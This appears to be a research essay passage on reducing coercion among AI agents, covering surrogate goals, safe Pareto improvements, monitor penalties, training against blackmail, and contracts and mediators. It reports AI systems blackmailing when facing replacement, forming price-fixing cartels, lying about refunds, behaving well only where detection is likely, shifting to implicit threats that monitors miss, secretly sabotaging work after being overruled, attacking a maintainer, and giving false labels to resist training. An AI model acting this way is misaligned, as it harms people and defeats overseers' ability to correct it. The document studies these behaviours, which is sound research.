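Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely. Three-step scaffolding was slightly worse, and prompting was much worse. The version with the fine-tuned translator also beat prompting. The ranking was the same across models, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that it produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning also worked better on the model's own answers than on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

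Scaffolding had the smallest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as an accidental fire or an art performance. A model with a well-behaved surrogate goal should act in these scenarios as it did without the goal. With three-step scaffolding, the chance that a model would act to save the money changed by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. It changed by about 9 points with fine-tuning and slightly over 5 with prompting. When the prompted models had to answer without reasoning first, it changed by more than 10 points.

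Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting did not affect GPT-4's scores, but it made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of the tests, mostly because the model refused more questions.

These results show that a developer can give a language model a fairly precise surrogate goal. They don't show whether threateners would target that goal, because the threats were written into the scenarios. The scenarios were also simpler than many real disputes, with two possible responses and an obvious harmless equivalent for each threat. For example, if Bob's agent could run its own advertisements to counter Alice's, it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better with a prompt alone.

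### Agreeing on a milder conflict

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off however they would otherwise have bargained. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Before the real game, both players write down a move and agree to let these moves decide what happens. The payoffs, with the first player's first, are:

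| Moves | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from the second player's option to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never normally use this option, because swerving is better for them. In the new game, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve.

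Every payoff in the new game is half the original plus 2.5, so the strategic problem is the same. In both games, a player should dare only if the chance that the other player will dare is below one in six. Whatever the players would have done originally, they can expect to act the same way in the new game and be at least as well off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found that allowing payments between players made such improvements possible in many more randomly generated games.

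Players have to trust each other to keep the agreement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies agreements that need only commitments others can check afterwards, such as contracts a court can enforce. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each side instead hands its decisions to a computer program. The programs bargain as they otherwise would, but if their demands conflict, they switch to an outcome that is better for both sides.

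Agents can also be tempted to bargain harder when they expect a milder conflict. The new game of Chicken avoids this within the game by keeping the players' real incentives in proportion, but a surrogate goal doesn't, because the harm no longer matters to the principal. Once Alice can only burn her own money, Bob would be better off with an agent that always refused her demands. If Alice expects him to switch to one, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements.

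The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore examines when the other side would have reason to take part. One condition is that an agent must make the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the arrangement. A stricter condition is that it must make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary. Bob might satisfy Alice by giving his agent the surrogate goal first and leaving every later bargaining decision to it. She would then need to check only the agent's goal, not what Bob would have done without it.

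## Training and rules that make agents less likely to threaten

A target can make threats unprofitable by refusing them, but it suffers whenever a threatener follows through. Developers and platform operators can instead make agents less likely to threaten by penalising threats, changing how the agents learn, or changing the rules under which they deal with each other.

### Penalties and detection

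In the usual example, the threatener demands 20, loses 30 whenever it carries out the harm, and gets its way with 80% of targets, so it gains 10 per threat on average. Suppose a monitor detects each threat with probability r and imposes a penalty f. Threats stop paying when

r·f > 10

To deter threats, the penalty must exceed 40 if the monitor catches a quarter of them, and 200 if it catches one in twenty. In training, the penalty can be deducted from the agent's reward. But an agent that learns by trial and error responds only to penalties it has received, so if detection is rare, it may collect many payments before its first penalty.

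A monitor that penalises only the harm, not the threat, misses the four in five threats that succeed, so r·f has to exceed 50. This assumes that the threatener is bound to follow through. If it isn't, the penalty gives it another reason not to carry out its threats, which makes them less credible.

A flat penalty can also lead to larger demands. When targets' beliefs were spread evenly, a demand of 35 was the most profitable, gaining 12.25. An expected penalty of 11 turns the gain from a demand of 20 into a loss of 1, but a demand of 35 still gains 1.25.

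Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. If the monitor mistakes one in twenty ordinary refusals to trade for threats, an honest agent facing a penalty of 200 loses an average of 10 per refusal. Training would then teach it to accept bad deals.

### Threats that the monitor misses

Announced threats are easier to spot than implicit ones, in which the agent harms targets after they refuse and lets them work out the pattern. If implicit threats succeed with only 70% of targets, because some never connect the harm to their refusal, the agent gains 5 on average, compared with 10 from announced threats. An unmonitored agent would therefore do better to announce its threats.

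Suppose a monitor now catches half of all announced threats and no implicit ones, with a penalty of 30 for each threat caught. The agent then loses 5 on average from an announced threat but still gains 5 from an implicit one, so training favours the implicit form. Targets' average loss per threat rises from 36 to 44, because more of them refuse and suffer the harm of 100. The monitor would have to catch more than one in six implicit threats to remove the incentive to make them.

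The closest evidence of such a shift comes from business simulations and concerns price-fixing more than threats. Andon Labs suspected that Claude Fable 5 avoided misconduct according to how detectable it was. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* gives an example that fits this suspicion, in which the model told a competitor it would not agree to fix prices while privately planning to match the competitor's prices. However, matching prices can be ordinary competition, and one example can't show that a penalty in training caused the difference.

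According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 also considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules didn't forbid what it was doing, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so because it feared the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. An agent that holds back only because it expects a penalty has no reason to hold back where r is low.

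But Opus 4.8 frequently and openly threatened other agents with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices. In one message, it told a competitor that it and a third agent had "far deeper reserves" and that the competitor would run out of money first.

A developer can look for implicit threats without reading any messages by comparing how often the agent harms a scripted target that always refuses with how often it harms one that always complies. Penalising the difference would discourage both explicit and implicit threats, but it would also penalise legitimate conditions, such as a shop refusing to hand over goods without payment.

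### Teaching a model why not to blackmail

Penalties discourage one method of pursuing an agent's aims without changing the aims themselves. Anthropic's researchers have also tried to change what its models value. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from the blackmail that Claude Opus 4 had committed when facing replacement. They concluded that nearly all of the relevant safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When the model acted alone in a fictional office scenario, it behaved as its original training text suggested an AI in such a story would.

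Researchers tested several kinds of extra training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 or its underlying model. Three of the tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table's first four rows show the average misconduct rate across these tests, and the last row shows the blackmail rate in a separate experiment.

| Added training | Before | After |
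|---|---|---|
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 22% | 15% |
| Refusals that explain the ethical reasons | 22% | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's values, and stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

The first two rows show how much the reasons mattered. The model refused to misbehave in every example in both sets, but the set without reasons removed only about a third of the misconduct. The reasons were part of the visible answer, not private reasoning.

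The advice in the fourth row was much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. It still matched the best result from the similar scenarios with about one twenty-eighth of the data. This result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The misconduct rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written statement of its values.

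These results support the idea that the original blackmail came partly from imitation, since the stories reduced blackmail even though they were not about it. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, perhaps because the model then drew less on its training as Claude.

In experiments with smaller models, the effects survived further reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that phase were meant to teach harmlessness and did not reward the models for beating competitors. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning misconduct in an environment that rewards it.

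A developer can also change the prompt or the goal. Removing both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement ended the blackmail in the original study. How the stakes are presented can also affect what models do. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Adding explicit numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 10.6 percentage points. For an agent that competes for profit, a more direct change is to reward its own profit rather than its lead over others.

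### Whether the improvement carries over

Training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the test score more than it improves the model's general behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training did not reduce misconduct in broader audits, while the model trained on ethical advice did better in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

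A companion post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. That includes Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but in Andon Labs' vending simulation, these two models and Mythos Preview formed cartels, lied about refunds or used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. A model can therefore stop blackmailing executives and still put improper pressure on competitors.

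Coercive tactics also disappeared and returned between releases. For example, Opus 4.8 stopped using supply as leverage, but Fable 5 planned to use it again. Anthropic's own alignment tests rated the model behind Fable 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, so they did not reflect the change that Andon Labs saw. A company that updates its agent can't assume that the new version will avoid coercion as well as the old one did.

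Opus 4.8 was also a worse trader than Opus 4.7, paying suppliers about twice as much and sending roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent ones. But a trading agent evidently doesn't have to collude to do well, since GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation to fix prices and still outperformed both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the competitive version. A developer who blamed Opus 4.8's poor performance on its restraint could therefore be wrong.

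Newer models from other developers still assist with blackmail in some situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped its user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. Because the user wanted to make the threat, a model trained only not to blackmail for its own ends might still have helped.

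### A legitimate way to object

An agent that can raise a conflict openly has less need to coerce anyone. Claude Opus 4 tended to plead its case when Anthropic's original test allowed it.

Lynch and colleagues measured how an outlet affected another kind of misconduct. They asked Claude models to judge from transcripts whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They also told the Claude models that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse.

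When five Claude models acting as judges had only two labels to choose from, they gave the false one in 62% to 86% of calls. When they could also decline to label the transcript, they gave the false label in 4% to 27%. Most of the dishonest answers became open refusals, but none of the judges gave the correct label. A stricter definition of compliance, without the option to decline, also reduced false labels, to between 7% and 23%. The experiment suggests that when an agent has a permitted way to object, it will often use it, but it didn't test whether the agent would give up a threat.

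Giving an agent a way to object may not help if it won't accept the answer. In another of the simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro learned that it had twice objected to an experiment, and that the project leader had overruled it and restricted its posting rights. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another eight. Other models in the same position often intervened without permission too, but almost always told the team.

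The same problem has occurred outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that first used the proper channel to submit code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. After a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision.

Someone also has to act on complaints. The vending simulation in which Opus 5 broke its truces included a way to escalate problems to management, but according to TechRepublic, oversight did not intervene. But if complaints have automatic consequences, an agent can threaten others with them. In Smith and colleagues' scheduling game, reporting the other assistant for misconduct was one of the two ways to coerce it. A reporting system therefore needs to check claims before it penalises anyone, and to penalise false claims.

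### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Rules can also give agents a way to protect a deal without threatening each other. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several such rules in an April 2026 study of six language models. The models played four games in which each player is tempted to take advantage of the others:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
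- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common benefit
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A contract could require a lone defector to pay the other player 2. The defector would then get 1 and the cooperator 2, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would be enough.

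A mediator is a third party that players can ask to move for them. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting. A player never does worse by delegating than by defecting, so neither has to trust the other.

The models proposed their own contracts and mediators, voted on them, and then chose whether to take part in the winning scheme. In the other conditions, they either kept playing the same partner or met a new one each round and saw a record of past play. The results combine all four games, with 0% meaning the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates:

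| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earned more became more common, as if users were switching to them. The cooperation is therefore unlikely to have depended on a few generous models. Every model had instructions to maximise its own points, and the models usually gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating.

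The gains from contracts were uneven at first. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. A contract can move payoffs between players, so an agent that proposes or accepts bad terms can lose a lot even when contracts benefit the group.

Reputation worked poorly partly because the models made little use of good records. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, so a few early defections could spread through the group. Giving the models more history made this worse, although in theory it should help them tell a defector from an agent that was punishing one.

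Cobben and colleagues got a different ranking. They described each arrangement in the prompt of a one-off scenario, and six models chose their moves. Mediators raised the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points, but contracts raised it by only 3. These contracts only fixed a player's action; the study tested payments separately. In Chicken, contracts raised mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, because models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. Non-binding messages raised crashes to 26%. A commitment to give way can invite the other side to press harder, so a safe agreement has to bind both sides.

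Neither study gave the agents a separate way to harm each other, so their results concern cooperation more than threats. But a contract could weaken the supplier's threat directly. Suppose A must pay B compensation for every shipment it stops. B earns 6 a day if it pays the surcharge of 4, so if the compensation is above 6, B should refuse even if it is certain that A will stop. A would lose the compensation on top of the 10 it already loses by stopping. The protection lasts only as long as the contract, and A could still demand better terms when the contract is up for renewal.

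### Training partners and horizon

A developer can also remove the reward for coercion by choosing the agent's training partners and the time horizon of its training. In the usual example, a threat must succeed 60% of the time to break even. If a quarter of the partners always refuse and the rest give in 80% of the time, threats just break even. Adding more partners who always refuse makes threats unprofitable.

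This works only if the agent can't tell the partners apart. An agent that can identify a partner from its first few moves, as Weis and colleagues' agents could, might learn to leave the stubborn partners alone and threaten the others.

Removing every partner that gives in from training could also remove cooperation, because Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents cooperated with each other only if they had also trained with naive learners. Partners that reward fair terms and resist unfair ones, like Chen and Fu's unbending players, might teach an agent to cooperate without making extortion profitable.

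Shortening an agent's horizon involves a similar trade-off. Agent A gains from stopping a shipment only if its discount factor is above about 0.71, while the unforgiving player in the prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation at anything above 0.5. A discount factor of 0.6 would therefore rule out A's threat and still allow cooperation. But if stopping a shipment reduced A's payoff by only 3 instead of 10, A would gain from the threat at any discount factor above 0.43, and a horizon short enough to prevent the threat would also prevent cooperation. A short horizon is thus most useful against threats that would greatly reduce the agent's own payoff if carried out, which are already the least attractive to it.

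Frequently changing agents' partners would stop a threatener from wearing down one target and collecting from it later. The gap between repeated play and reputation in Tewolde and colleagues' study suggests that it would also weaken the relationships that support cooperation.

Telling a language model that a relationship will be short differs from shortening its training horizon. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma between 70% and 90%, and cooperation between fixed partners hardly changed. With changing partners, cooperation was higher when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts.

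### Keeping enforcement without threats

The main objection to suppressing threats is that agreements depend on them. The unforgiving player in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, sustains cooperation by threatening to defect if the other player does. Tewolde and colleagues' proof that all their rules can support cooperation also relies on a threat, since anyone who departs from the agreed play faces a return to the bad outcome. An agent that could never retaliate would be easy to exploit, like the Diplomacy agents that never did.

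One possible rule would let an agent punish another party only for breaking terms that both accepted beforehand. A power company could then disconnect a customer who hadn't paid for electricity already used. A supplier could not stop shipments to obtain a new surcharge, because the buyer never agreed to pay it. The rule could also limit the punishment to the loss the breach caused, which would rule out deleting someone's files over a missed payment. But an agent that judges its own disputes has an incentive to find breaches, and a learned policy may not distinguish permitted punishments from forbidden ones.

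Another reply is to move enforcement to a third party, such as a court, a marketplace or the mediator in the experiments. Agents that cannot punish each other can then still face consequences for breaking an agreement. An enforced payment also wastes less than a carried-out threat. In the usual example, the harm leaves the two sides worse off by a combined 130, whereas a payment of 20 transfers 20 from one to the other.

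The third party must be able to observe what happened and have the power to collect. It also needs limits, because an enforcer that agents can't avoid is well placed to coerce them, like the pricing-software company in Harrington and Ortner's model. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, the players knew the mediator's full plan in advance and could decline to delegate, so the mediator had little room to make new demands.

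Better enforcement can also protect agreements that harm outsiders. Opus 4.8 warned of a price war to punish competitors for breaking an agreement they had accepted, but the agreement was a cartel that cost customers money. A marketplace that enforced contracts between agents would first have to check how each contract affects buyers.
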